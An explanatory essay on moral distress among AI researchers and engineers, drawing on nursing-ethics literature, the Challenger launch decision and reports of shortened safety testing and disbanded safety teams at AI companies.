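# Moral distress among AI researchers and engineers: how value conflicts over safety turn into silence or departure

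## What is moral distress, and does it occur in technical work?

Moral distress is the suffering people feel when they judge that an action is right but cannot take it because of the organisation they work in. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term in 1984, in a textbook on nursing ethics, and most of what researchers have learnt about it since then concerns hospital staff. It is less clear whether the term also describes engineers, particularly those who build and test artificial intelligence.

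In a hypothetical case, an evaluator works at a frontier AI company, one of the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training. The company runs huge amounts of text and other data through it, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the data well, and then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Nobody writes the resulting abilities by hand, so evaluators have to test for them because they can't find them by reading the code.

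The evaluator runs safety evaluations, which test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release. An evaluation might test whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network. She judges that she needs three weeks to test the new model. She would spend the first week building tasks hard enough to be informative and giving the model the tools a determined criminal would use, since a careless test understates what a model can do. She would spend the second running each task many times, because a model that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth. In the third, she would read the records and repeat the tests on the final version, which other teams are still changing.

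The company has announced a launch date, so she gets five days, enough for the automated question sets and a single pass through a few of the longer tasks. Her report will go to the executives who decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests. It will truthfully state that the tests found no dangerous ability. She expects the executives to read too much into this, and she thinks it is wrong to release the model on that basis. Her manager sympathises, but the date does not change.

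### Jameton's definition

Jameton developed the idea of moral distress from classroom discussions. In *What Moral Distress in Nursing History Could Suggest about the Future*, Jameton (2017) recalls his students, some of them senior nurses, telling stories of hospital work they regretted. Doctors had ordered them to carry out painful procedures on patients who, in the nurses' experience, could not be saved. A common example was suctioning the airways of people who had been on respirators for weeks and would not live to leave the hospital. The nurses tended to call these situations dilemmas, although they did not doubt what was right.

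Jameton separated three kinds of moral problem, and *Moral distress* (Brown and Solbakk, 2026) reproduces the original wording. Moral uncertainty is being unsure which principles or values apply, "or even what the moral problem is". A moral dilemma arises when two or more clear principles apply and support incompatible actions. A person in moral distress knows which action is right, but institutional constraints make it "nearly impossible" to take.

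Brown and Solbakk give examples that distinguish moral uncertainty, moral dilemmas and moral distress. A clinician may be uncertain whether aggressive treatment of a severely impaired newborn benefits the child at all. A clinician faces a dilemma when parents refuse, on religious grounds, a blood transfusion that their young child needs, because saving the child's life conflicts with respecting the parents' right to decide. A nurse is in moral distress when she is sure that continued treatment only prolongs a dying patient's suffering but has no authority to resist the doctor's order. The evaluator would be uncertain if she could not tell whether a small chance of helping a criminal ought to delay a useful product. She would have a dilemma if she had promised confidentiality but also believed that the public should know about the testing. In the case as described, she is in moral distress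 because she has made up her mind but lacks the time and authority to act on it.

A constraint is whatever keeps a person from acting on a judgement. Jameton listed institutional constraints: the dominance of doctors over nurses, hospital policies, short staffing and time pressure. Later writers added internal ones, and Epstein and Delgado, in *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress* (2010), mention fear of losing one's job, self-doubt and anxiety about creating conflict. They also argue that training in ethical reasoning helps people with dilemmas, who need to weigh one justification against another. A person in moral distress has usually done that already, so the organisation needs examining, including who in it is accountable for what.

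The word "knows" is too strong for most real cases, and much of the later dispute over the definition starts with it. Brown and Solbakk replace it with what a person believes is right, arguing that a mistaken conviction feels the same to the person who holds it as a correct one. They draw a comparison with fear, since someone can be truly afraid of a thing that poses no threat. This change matters a good deal for technical work, where the person who objects is often estimating a risk and may well be wrong.

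Jameton refined the idea in 1993, in a passage that *The moral significance of moral distress* (2026) quotes. Initial distress is the frustration, anger and anxiety that people feel when they face institutional obstacles or conflict with others about values. Reactive distress is what they feel "when they do not act upon their initial distress". The evaluator's anger on the day she learns of the five days is initial distress. If she then says nothing and signs the report, the distress she feels afterwards is reactive, and part of it is about herself.

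### Moral residue and the crescendo effect

Many later authors treat reactive distress as the distress that lingers, and call it moral residue. The two are close, but Jameton's wording ties reactive distress to a failure to act, while residue is whatever distress remains after the situation has passed. The usual description of residue comes from the philosopher Françoise Baylis and the chaplain George Webster, who wrote in 2000 that it is what people carry with them from times when "we have seriously compromised ourselves or allowed ourselves to be compromised".

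In 2009 the nursing researchers Elizabeth Epstein and Ann Hamric combined moral distress and moral residue in a model. In *Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect*, they start from the observation that distressing events recur in hospitals, and they doubt that moral distress can ever be removed from hospitals entirely. Epstein and Delgado illustrate the model with the case of Mr Jones, an 82-year-old nursing-home resident with dementia who kicks and punches his caregivers. Three staff members have needed emergency treatment. The nurses are sure that he needs some sedation, but his wife refuses it, and the doctors, who see him only briefly, play the problem down.

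The nurses' distress starts within days of Mr Jones's arrival and climbs as each appeal fails. When he has a stroke and goes to hospital, their distress falls steeply but not to zero, because they remember that nobody listened and that the right thing did not happen. This remaining distress is the residue. When the next violent patient arrives, the nurses start from that raised level, and the new case also reminds them of the old one, so their distress peaks higher than before. It falls again when the case ends, but settles at a higher floor. After several rounds, the peaks form one rising line and the floors form another, and these lines are the model's two crescendos.

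In *Ann Hamric, Ph.D., RN, FAAN, Interview Transcript* (2013), recorded for the University of Kentucky's Moral Distress Education Project, Hamric describes how moral distress builds up on a ward. A physician complained to her that the nurses were being emotional about a patient who had only just come in. She answered that the patient was too much like five earlier ones who had done badly. If the distress keeps building, she says, some people object, either constructively or by sulking, some grow numb and tell themselves that one gets used to it, and others quit. Her example of quitting is a nurse whose team was concealing an error from the family of a young man who never woke up after routine surgery. The nurse put his chart on the bed, told his mother to read it, walked out and resigned.

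The evidence for this model is narrower than its frequent citation suggests. The idea came out of Epstein's doctoral interviews with nurses and doctors in newborn intensive care. She asked each of them about one baby who had died after a decision to withdraw treatment, and they kept telling her, unprompted, about other babies. This supports the claim that old cases affect how people experience new ones, but it does not establish that distress rises in steps. Hamric (2012), in *Empirical Research on Moral Distress*, wrote that the model had "yet to be directly tested", that researchers had no separate measure of residue, and that they needed to follow people over time.

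Later studies test the model only indirectly. If residue accumulates, long-serving staff should generally be more distressed than newcomers. Epstein and Delgado report two studies that found a correlation between distress and years of experience and one that did not. *Exploration of the Association between Nurses' Moral Distress and Secondary Traumatic Stress* (2017) reports the opposite pattern among mental health nurses. Those who had been longer in their post were less distressed, and nurses over forty scored 62.7 on average, against about 100 in every other age group. These figures cannot refute the model, because it predicts that some distressed nurses will leave, and so be missing from the surveys, and that others will go numb, and so score low. Settling the question would require measuring the same people repeatedly.

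Maunder, Heeney and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job*, surveyed the same Toronto hospital staff six times over fifteen months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Staff who had become detached from their patients at the start (one component of burnout) had more moral distress half a year later, and those with more distress had more burnout by the end. Burnout and moral distress therefore seem to reinforce each other. But the analysis used only one measurement of moral distress for each person, so it cannot show whether each new episode started from a higher level of distress than the last. The crescendo effect is best treated as a plausible hypothesis from interviews in one specialty. If it holds outside hospitals, it could occur at a company that releases a new AI model every few months, each time on a compressed testing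 schedule, because staff would repeatedly face similar episodes.

### The Challenger launch decision

Jameton's definition does not mention patients. *What is 'moral distress'?* (Morley, Ives and colleagues, 2017) analyses it as requiring only a moral judgement and an institutional constraint on acting on that judgement. The paper collects twenty definitions, including a later one by Jameton that calls moral distress common in complex societies and applies it to people who have clear moral judgements about social practices but "have difficulty in finding a venue in which to express concerns". Jameton reports that the concept has spread to pharmacy, social work and veterinary care, and the University of Essex's *What is Moral Distress?* notes its use in writing about academia. The definition can therefore apply to engineers, but only evidence from actual engineers can show whether their experience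 is the same. One case has an unusually full record because a presidential commission took sworn testimony on it within weeks.

Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built the space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters in segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings had to seal the gap against burning gas within a fraction of a second of ignition. After an unusually cold launch in January 1985, Roger Boisjoly, one of the company's seal specialists, examined the recovered boosters and found blackened grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to spring back into a gap. In July 1985 he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, that a joint failure could kill people, and he pressed for a team to work only on this problem. The company set one up, but Boisjoly spent the autumn complaining that it lacked support.

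On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers and managers held a teleconference with NASA officials. *Challenger* was due to launch the next morning, and the forecast for Florida was well below freezing. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson presented the evidence on the seals, and Lund gave the company's recommendation not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the temperature of the coldest previous flight. NASA's booster managers objected strongly. Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. The managers also had a technical point, because gas had leaked past a seal on one of the warmer flights too, and the engineers could not quantify the added danger.

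Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said a management decision was necessary. Boisjoly and Thompson went through the evidence again and stopped when they saw it was having no effect. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to recommend launching, without polling the engineers. When the line reopened, Thiokol gave NASA the new recommendation. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign it, and a vice-president signed instead. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board. The commission, led by William Rogers, traced the accident to a failed joint in the right-hand booster and concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself, against its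 engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

Boisjoly gave the commission his memos and testified. Afterwards the company kept him away from its dealings with NASA, and some colleagues shunned him. He had headaches and depression, was diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, went on extended sick leave in 1986 and never returned to his job. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility, and he spent much of his later life talking to engineering students about ethics. Bob Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer who had opposed the launch, told NPR thirty years later that he still blamed himself.

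Boisjoly and his colleagues judged that launching in such cold put the crew in unacceptable danger, and they said so before the launch. They faced several constraints at once. The engineers had no vote, the customer was impatient, and only hours remained. The burden of proof had also shifted. Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas in earlier reviews the contractor had had to show that it was safe.

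Jameton's critics ask whether it is ever really impossible to act, and the same question applies to Boisjoly. He might have tried to reach someone more senior at NASA that night. But he told the commission that he had had his say and that managers have the right to take an engineer's advice and then decide. He accepted the division of labour that kept him from stopping the launch, and a constraint that a person accepts is harder to see than a threat.

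The distress is the least certain of the three elements, at least as to its cause. Boisjoly was angry and frustrated that night, which is initial distress in Jameton's sense. His later illness followed seven deaths, a public inquiry and the hostility of people he worked with, and nobody can say how much of it came from being overruled. The illness also doesn't fit Jameton's description of reactive distress, because Boisjoly had acted on his initial distress as far as he thought he properly could. Hamric and Lucia Wocial's definition, also in Morley and colleagues' collection, suits him better because it covers people whose "attempted actions fail to achieve the desired outcome". Ebeling's thirty years of self-reproach are about as clear an example of residue as any in the nursing literature.

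### How an engineer's position differs from a nurse's

The nurses in Jameton's classroom had caused the pain with their own hands, whereas Boisjoly worked some two thousand miles from the launch pad, and the evaluator will never meet anyone whom the model harms. Such distance might weaken the distress, but the Toronto hospital study offers little evidence either way. In that study, 79 per cent of staff without regular patient contact had minimal scores, but the questionnaire covered things like substandard patient care and futile treatment, which people away from the wards seldom see. Maunder and colleagues expected low scores from them for that reason. A comparable scale for engineers would have to cover shortened tests and overruled warnings.

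Distance may also leave an episode of moral distress without a clear end. In the crescendo model, distress drops when the patient dies or leaves. A rocket launch gives an engineer a similar endpoint within minutes, whether it succeeds or fails. A released AI model stays in use for months, and its evaluator may never learn whether it had the ability she did not have time to test for.

Clinicians and engineers both deal in odds, but clinicians see the suffering in front of them, while the engineer objects to a harm that will probably not happen this time. Hamric describes intensive-care doctors who treat aggressively for the sake of the one patient in a hundred who may walk out, and nurses who see the needless suffering of the other ninety-nine. The shuttle, by contrast, had flown 24 times before *Challenger*, and every crew had come home. If the joint had held on 28 January, Boisjoly's colleagues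 would have remembered him as the man who nearly cancelled a good launch, although his judgement of the risk would have been just as sound. Most overruled warnings are not followed by the harm they warned of. The evaluator's model will quite likely go out after five days of testing with no visible disaster, and her manager will have some reason to offer five days again. She gets no confirmation that she was right, and she may have been wrong.

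Engineers also differ from nurses in professional standing, and not always to their disadvantage. A nurse holds a licence, works under a professional code and owes a duty to a particular patient. Accredited American hospitals must have some method for dealing with ethical problems, usually an ethics committee, though Hamric has seen such committees miss moral distress completely. Yet nurses have had to struggle for generations for authority over their own work, and Jameton counts that struggle among the origins of the concept of moral distress. Most engineers in American industry need no licence, and AI researchers have no licensing body and no code that anyone can enforce against an employer. But they tend to have good pay and other job offers, so they have less to lose by refusing than many nurses do.

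Technical workers often lack a say that matches their expertise. A nurse who objects to a treatment contradicts a doctor with more medical training. At Thiokol, by contrast, nobody in the room knew the seals better than Boisjoly, but he had no vote. The evaluator likewise knows more than anyone else in her company about what the five days did not cover.

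## How does it differ from dilemma, burnout and moral injury?

The evaluator who gets five days instead of three weeks fits Jameton's definition because she has decided what ought to happen and cannot make it happen. People at work are often less sure. Over the past two decades, writers on nursing ethics have disagreed about whether distress counts as moral distress when the person is unsure what ought to happen. The answer affects whom a survey counts and what kind of help an employer offers.

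### The narrow and broad definitions

Suppose the evaluator can't decide whether five days is too little. The automated question sets are good, similar models have shown no dangerous ability, and a delay would keep a useful product from people who want it. She still loses sleep over the question. This is moral distress on the broad definition, but not on the narrow one, which follows Jameton, because she hasn't reached a judgement that the company could stop her from acting on.

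The philosopher Carina Fourie, one of the main defenders of the broad definition, compares two versions of a case in *Who Is Experiencing What Kind of Moral Distress?* (2017). A nurse is caring for a terminally ill child whose parents insist on aggressive treatment. In one version, he is sure that the treatment only prolongs her suffering, but the parents' decision prevents him from acting on that judgment. In the other, neither he nor the parents know whether to continue. Fourie calls the first "constraint-distress" and the second "uncertainty-distress", and counts both as moral distress. She argues that people care about moral distress because the situations that cause it tend to harm patients and staff, and that uncertainty can do this too. But she doesn't want researchers to combine the two into a single total, because nurses have less say over treatment than doctors and so probably suffer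 more constraint-distress, which the total would hide.

In *The Standard Account of Moral Distress and Why We Should Keep It*, McCarthy and Monteverde (2018) defend the narrow definition. They argue that a dilemma challenges a person's ability to act morally until she finds the better option, whereas a constraint stops her from acting on it once she has found it. They accept that uncertain people suffer too, and that a person can face both, for instance when she is torn between two obligations and someone forces her to choose one. They worry that a definition covering every kind of moral difficulty will draw attention away from the institutions that stop people from acting.

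Much of this dispute is about words, because McCarthy and Monteverde use "moral distress" for what Fourie calls constraint-distress. Both sides would also offer the uncertain nurse something like an ethics consultation. The choice of definition matters most when someone reports a single figure. A company that knows only that its evaluators score highly for moral distress in the broad sense can't tell whether they need advice or more authority to act.

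It can also be hard to tell the two conditions apart from outside. The bioethicist Stephen Campbell and his colleagues, who also favour a broad definition, describe a junior surgeon whose seniors give him too many complex and vulnerable patients. He fears harming someone and doesn't know whether to keep operating or to complain. Lucia Wocial replied that Jameton's definition already covers him, because his lack of confidence is an internal constraint. Morley, Bradbury-Jones and Ives (2020), in *Reasons to Redefine Moral Distress*, answer that the surgeon may be unable to see the right course even if an onlooker can. An evaluator who hesitates to object to a launch could be in the same position. She may fear for her job or doubt her data, and she may not know which is holding her back.

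### Morley's conditions

Georgina Morley, a nurse and ethicist, and her colleagues have done the most to develop a broad definition of moral distress. In their review of twenty definitions, they proposed that it consists of the experience of a moral event, psychological distress, and a direct causal relation between the two. They consider each of these conditions necessary and the three together sufficient.

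The newer definition includes psychological distress because Jameton's 1984 wording mentions only a judgement and a constraint. Read literally, that wording would allow someone to be in moral distress without feeling anything. The newer definition replaces the judgement and the constraint with a "moral event" because researchers had found staff who were distressed by dilemmas and uncertainty. The causal condition excludes distress that merely coincides with a moral problem. For example, if an evaluator is miserable about her divorce in the week of a rushed launch, that misery is not moral distress.

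Morley and her colleagues rejected a popular definition of moral distress as damage to a person's moral integrity, arguing that integrity is just as hard to define. Their own term, "moral event", had a similar weakness because the review did not settle what counts as one. To find out, they interviewed 21 critical care nurses at two British trauma hospitals, for two hours or more each, in *What is 'moral distress' in nursing?* (Morley, Bradbury-Jones and Ives, 2019). They did not define moral distress beforehand, so that the nurses could explain what it meant to them. The nurses described five kinds of event, and the evaluator's case can illustrate each.

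| Moral event | What the nurses described | A version for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | They felt they knew what was right but could not do it | She asks for three weeks and gets five days |
| Tension | They felt that something was wrong but kept it to themselves | She thinks the testing is too short and tells nobody |
| Conflict | They challenged other people openly | She argues with her manager about the launch date |
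| Dilemma | They had two obligations and could not meet both | She has promised confidentiality but thinks the public should know |
| Uncertainty | They could not tell what was right | She can't decide whether five days is enough |

The list is less broad than it looks, because the first three rows all involve a constraint. Nurses who described conflict had almost always lost the argument to someone with more authority, and nurses who described tension felt unable to speak. Only dilemma and uncertainty go beyond Jameton's definition. One senior nurse, Phoebe, said that uncertainty would probably make her feel worse than being overruled. She can argue with the doctor and get an answer when she knows that a treatment is wrong, but when she only senses it, she can't argue and feels guilty for not knowing.

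These interviews are good evidence that some nurses use the term broadly, but weaker evidence about how researchers should use it. Seventeen of the 21 nurses were under 35, and Morley and her colleagues began with the broad definition as a working hypothesis, although they looked for accounts that contradicted it. In the 2020 paper, Morley and colleagues also argue that the broad definition is fairer, because some American hospitals now run consultation services for moral distress, and nobody would have to offer uncertain nurses help if they didn't count as having it. This is a reason to help those nurses, but a hospital could do that under another name.

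The interviews also raise questions about what causes moral residue. Isabelle, a nurse, had told the doctors that a terminally ill patient seemed to want to stop life-sustaining treatment. When she raised palliative care with the patient's partner, he became angry. She was later convinced that she had done the right thing, but she still felt guilty and said the day had left a scar. Morley and colleagues trace such guilt to the obligation that a person in a dilemma could not meet, and their summary of the five events lists no residue for constraint. Epstein and Hamric hold almost the reverse, that residue comes from repeated constraint. Twenty-one interviews cannot show that constraint leaves no residue, and Bob Ebeling's thirty years of self-reproach after *Challenger* suggest that constraint can leave residue.

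Jameton later moved towards the broad view. Some thirty years after his textbook, in a passage that Morley and colleagues quote, he described moral distress as "a moment of emotive immobility" that tends to ease once a person has chosen and acted. That is close to the indecision he had originally excluded.

### Moral stress

Management researchers use a separate term, moral stress, for some of these experiences. *Moral Stress* (Reynolds, Owens and Rubenstein, 2012) defines it as a state that comes from a person's uncertainty about "his or her ability to fulfill relevant moral obligations". A manager may know what she owes her staff, customers and shareholders and still doubt that she can meet all of those obligations.

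In their model, moral stress arises when several groups compete for limited resources, or when a person's roles make competing demands on her. The effect varies with how much attention she pays to the moral side of these demands. The evaluator could feel moral stress weeks before anyone sets a launch date. She knows she ought to test the model properly, but the product team wants her help with something else and she doesn't know how much time she will get. Once her manager tells her she has five days, the doubt ends, and from then on she feels moral distress. *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the term to AI work, applying it to people using an ethics toolkit in a large European city organisation.

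### Burnout, moral injury and other neighbours

Burnout is exhaustion from prolonged stress at work, together with detachment from the job and a sense of achieving little. Suppose the evaluator thinks five days is enough, but this is her fourth launch in a row and she has been working until midnight. She is worn out and no longer cares much what the tests show. She may well have burnout, but she does not have moral distress, because she doesn't think anyone is doing wrong. Some of the nurses in Morley's interviews likewise described experiences of moral distress that turned out, on discussion, to have no moral cause, and Morley and colleagues classed these as plain distress.

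The remedies differ too. Two more weeks of testing would relieve the original evaluator's moral distress but add to her workload, whereas the exhausted evaluator needs less work. Moral distress and burnout often occur together, though. *Moral distress among pediatric nurses* cites studies of healthcare staff in which moral distress rises with emotional exhaustion and burnout, and the Toronto hospital study found signs that each makes the other worse. Overwork can also be the constraint that causes moral distress. A nurse with too many patients may be both exhausted and distressed that she is neglecting them. No questionnaire can separate the two completely.

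Moral injury is a stronger term that comes from work with soldiers. In the 1990s the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay used it for the harm caused when someone in legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues shifted the emphasis to the person's own part, arguing that people can suffer lasting harm from committing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate their deepest moral beliefs. Guilt and shame are prominent in moral injury, while the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder developed mainly around fear.

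Suppose the evaluator signs her report, the company releases the model, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. Patients die, and it turns out that the longer tests would have shown the model could do this. If she still cannot forgive herself years later, moral injury in Litz's sense describes her condition better than moral distress does. Shay's sense would fit if the executives had known how limited the testing was and told the public it was thorough.

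The evaluator has moral distress on the day her manager refuses the extra time, whether or not any such harm follows. Moral injury can also occur without earlier distress. A colleague who thought five days was plenty and signed without hesitation could be just as badly hurt by the deaths. The boundary is least clear when distress builds up over years. Some writers on healthcare call that accumulation "moral injury", so either label could reasonably apply to Ebeling.

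Anxiety about the future of AI also differs from moral distress. Many people inside and outside the industry fear that AI will take their jobs or cause a catastrophe. Someone can have these fears without judging that she should take a particular action, and without an employer preventing her from taking it. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes similar worries among software staff, including uncertainty about which AI tools are worth learning. It also lists "accountability anxiety", which is close to moral distress and concerns engineers who may have to approve AI output that they can't adequately understand or check. An engineer who only fears blame is anxious, but she is in moral distress if she thinks it is wrong to approve unchecked code and must do it to meet a deadline.

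Jameton's later definition extends to judgements about society's practices, which makes this boundary harder to draw. It would cover a researcher who believes the whole industry should slow down but can find no one to tell. She has a judgement and an obstacle, though her employer may be only a small part of that obstacle. A researcher who is afraid but has no view about what anyone ought to do would still fall outside the definition.

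An ordinary disagreement with a manager usually lacks the distress, and often the moral judgement. The evaluator might prefer different tests from the ones her manager chose, but find his choice acceptable. Even a moral disagreement can end without much distress if she gets a proper answer. Phoebe told her interviewers that she drives the doctors mad by asking why, and that she is often content once they explain. When they don't convince her, she goes along with the plan but makes sure they know she disagrees. A disagreement becomes moral distress when the person still thinks the decision is wrong after hearing the reasons, and has to live with it or help carry it out.

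### When the sufferer is mistaken

Now suppose the evaluator is sure that the company is about to release a model it has barely tested, but she is wrong. Another team has spent a month testing an almost identical version with every tool a determined criminal might use, and the executives have the results. Nobody has told her, so she is as angry as she would be if she were right.

Cases like this are behind the most serious objection to the concept. *'Moral distress' – time to abandon a flawed nursing construct?* (Johnstone and Hutchinson, 2015) argues that nurses should give it up. According to the summary of their argument in *What is "moral distress" in nursing?* (Morley, 2018), Jameton's definition encourages nurses to take the "assumed rightness" of their own moral judgements for granted. A nurse who sees a disagreement as an obstacle to the right action has little reason to examine her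 own view. She then fails to develop the skills needed for ethical discussion, which damages her chances of a real part in decisions. *A philosophical reconstruction of moral distress* (2026) makes the related objection that much of the literature makes assumptions about how professionals reach their moral understanding of a situation when it should examine how they do so.

One reply, from Brown and Solbakk, is that moral distress requires only a belief about what is right, so the mistaken evaluator has it. This preserves the definition, but her distress no longer shows that the company has done anything wrong, which many people want the concept to do. Fourie writes that the distress of her constrained nurse signals a definite moral failure in the patient's care, but adds a condition in brackets, "assuming the nurse is correct in his moral assessment".

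Morley and her colleagues present the broad definition as a way to reduce overconfidence. Most of the nurses they interviewed spoke of thinking or feeling that something was wrong, and few claimed to know it. They cite a case report by two clinicians, April and April, who decided to treat a conflict over a patient as a disagreement among sincere people, rather than as a struggle between everyone else and what they called "the moral white knight who alone knows the right choice". The clinicians believed this approach had helped the team to agree. However, this is a single case reported by people who took part in it, and a broader definition does little to make someone who is already certain less so.

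Some evidence also suggests that people in moral distress do question themselves. McCarthy and Monteverde reproduce a composite account from one of the earliest interview studies, by the nursing researcher Judith Wilkinson. The nurse in the account has complained to her superiors and to the doctor, feels helpless, and wants to leave nursing. But she also wonders whether she is biased and asks, "What if I'm wrong?" Even if Jameton's definition encourages certainty in theory, the people it describes may not feel certain.

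A mistaken judgement can also have a cause that the organisation ought to fix. Reed and Rishel, whose work Morley and colleagues discuss, argue that hospitals often leave nurses out of treatment decisions and then expect them to carry those decisions out. A nurse in that position may misjudge a treatment because nobody has told her the reasons for it. Similarly, the evaluator would not have been mistaken if someone had shown her the other team's report. Her distress is poor evidence that the model is unsafe, but it has exposed a failure to share information.

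Johnstone and Hutchinson are therefore right that distress cannot settle who is correct, but the experience can still be real and the term useful. An employer who learns that an evaluator is distressed has to find out separately whether her judgement is sound and whether the constraint on her is justified. The manager's view needs the same scrutiny, because his calm doesn't prove that he is right.

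### Measuring it

Researchers usually measure moral distress by questionnaire. The nursing researcher Mary Corley developed the first Moral Distress Scale, which lists situations in which nurses cannot do what they think is right. Nurses rate how often each situation occurs and how much it disturbs them. Hamric and others revised the scale. In 2019, Epstein and colleagues published its best-known successor, the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals, which keeps the same structure but is also meant for doctors and other staff.

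This measure has 27 items, each describing a situation. They include continuing aggressive treatment because a family insists on it, lacking the resources to care for patients properly, and fearing retribution for speaking up. For each item, respondents rate how often it happens from 0 (never) to 4 (very frequently) and how distressing it is from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The researcher multiplies the two ratings and adds up the products:

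total score = (frequency × distress for item 1) + … + (frequency × distress for item 27)

One item concerns having to care for more patients than is safe. A nurse who rates it 3 for frequency and 4 for distress scores 3 × 4 = 12. The maximum score per item is 4 × 4 = 16, so the total for all 27 items ranges from 0 to 27 × 16 = 432.

Multiplying frequency by intensity is sensible because it keeps situations that never arise from adding to the score, however distressing they would be. But it also gives very different experiences the same score. A nurse who has been through one shattering episode (1 × 4) and a nurse with a constant mild irritation (4 × 1) both score 4. A nurse who has gone numb to something that happens every day scores 0 (4 × 0), although Hamric would count her among the people moral distress has harmed most.

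These scales also build in the narrow definition. Morley and colleagues point out that the older scales present constraint as the cause of moral distress and so cannot detect any other cause. Listing certain situations as distressing may also prompt respondents to see those situations that way. Some researchers have used such a scale but defined moral distress differently in the same paper, which makes their results hard to compare with those of other studies. Because the respondent alone decides what is wrong, the mistaken evaluator and the correct one would get the same score.

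A version for AI work would need new situations, since changing "patient" to "user" would make most items nonsensical. Besides shortened tests and overruled warnings, these could include signing a report that executives are likely to misread, seeing someone remove a warning from a summary, and having no access to the final version of a model before its release. Frequency ratings such as "very frequently" would also need redefining, because a nurse may meet the same problem on every shift, while an evaluator may see only a few launches a year. Asking respondents how certain they were at the time would separate constraint from uncertainty and let researchers on both sides of the dispute use the answers.

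Researchers would have to draw the items from interviews with people who do the work, then check that the answers don't simply measure burnout. There seems to be no published scale of this kind for people who build or test AI, although a small or recent one would be easy to miss. The closest scale measures another kind of strain. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) reports a survey of software professionals that used an existing questionnaire, reworded to refer to AI and software development. Its five dimensions cover workload and pace, intrusion into personal time, the difficulty of learning new tools, job insecurity and constant technological change. An engineer could score highly on all of these without ever thinking that her company was doing something wrong.

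## How do an AI company's priorities conflict with safety judgement?

A questionnaire for AI work would have to name the constraints people face in AI companies. Company documents and press reports show four broad kinds: too little time, too few people in the right roles, no authority over release, and competition. Competition comes from outside the company and often makes the other three worse.

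Such records can show that a company's priorities conflicted with someone's judgement about safety, but not that anyone suffered moral distress. An employee can lose an argument but find the decision reasonable and not be troubled by it.

### Time

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety testing. Other outlets repeated the story, so all the versions count as one piece of evidence. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that testers had recently had only days for their evaluations, with fewer resources and less thorough procedures. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless and thought the company should be more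 cautious now than before. The evaluator's five days are close to what these people described.

OpenAI rejected the criticism. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, according to Outsource Accelerator. Comparing months with days is crude, because automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need less testing. But former staff also said, in the same report, that OpenAI had tested earlier "checkpoints", copies of a model saved partway through training, and had then released a different version. Faster tests are less of an answer to that complaint. The evaluator wanted her third week so that she could repeat the tests on the final model.

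Safety rules can also cause time pressure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, at first required a full round of evaluations every three months. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, the company reported that it had finished one round three days late and believed the delay had improved the tests (Anthropic, 2026). Some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal, and it lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

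### Resources and roles

Even an evaluator who has enough time may lack colleagues whose job is to listen to her. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had dissolved the seven-person team and reassigned its members. OpenAI had created the team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with human-level abilities, benefits everyone. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist*, OpenAI called the reshuffle routine and said the members would do similar work in other groups, but did not specify their new posts.

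The team that OpenAI disbanded did not run safety evaluations, so disbanding it took no hours away from testing. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* describes the team's work as explaining the mission to staff and the public, and checking that the company's internal operations were consistent with it. An employee who thought a launch betrayed the mission did lose an obvious group to approach, although her own manager or a safety team might have served her better.

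In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The first explanation to circulate was "streamlining", as in the headline *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI then denied the report. A spokesperson said that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, ETV Bharat, 2026).

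*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Constantin had written that no single team had a complete view any more, whereas OpenAI's answer implies that Jain has one. Specialists inside a product or research group may catch problems earlier than a separate team would. But they may also answer to people with a launch to deliver, and a danger that falls between two areas may be nobody's responsibility. It isn't clear from the reports which of these happened.

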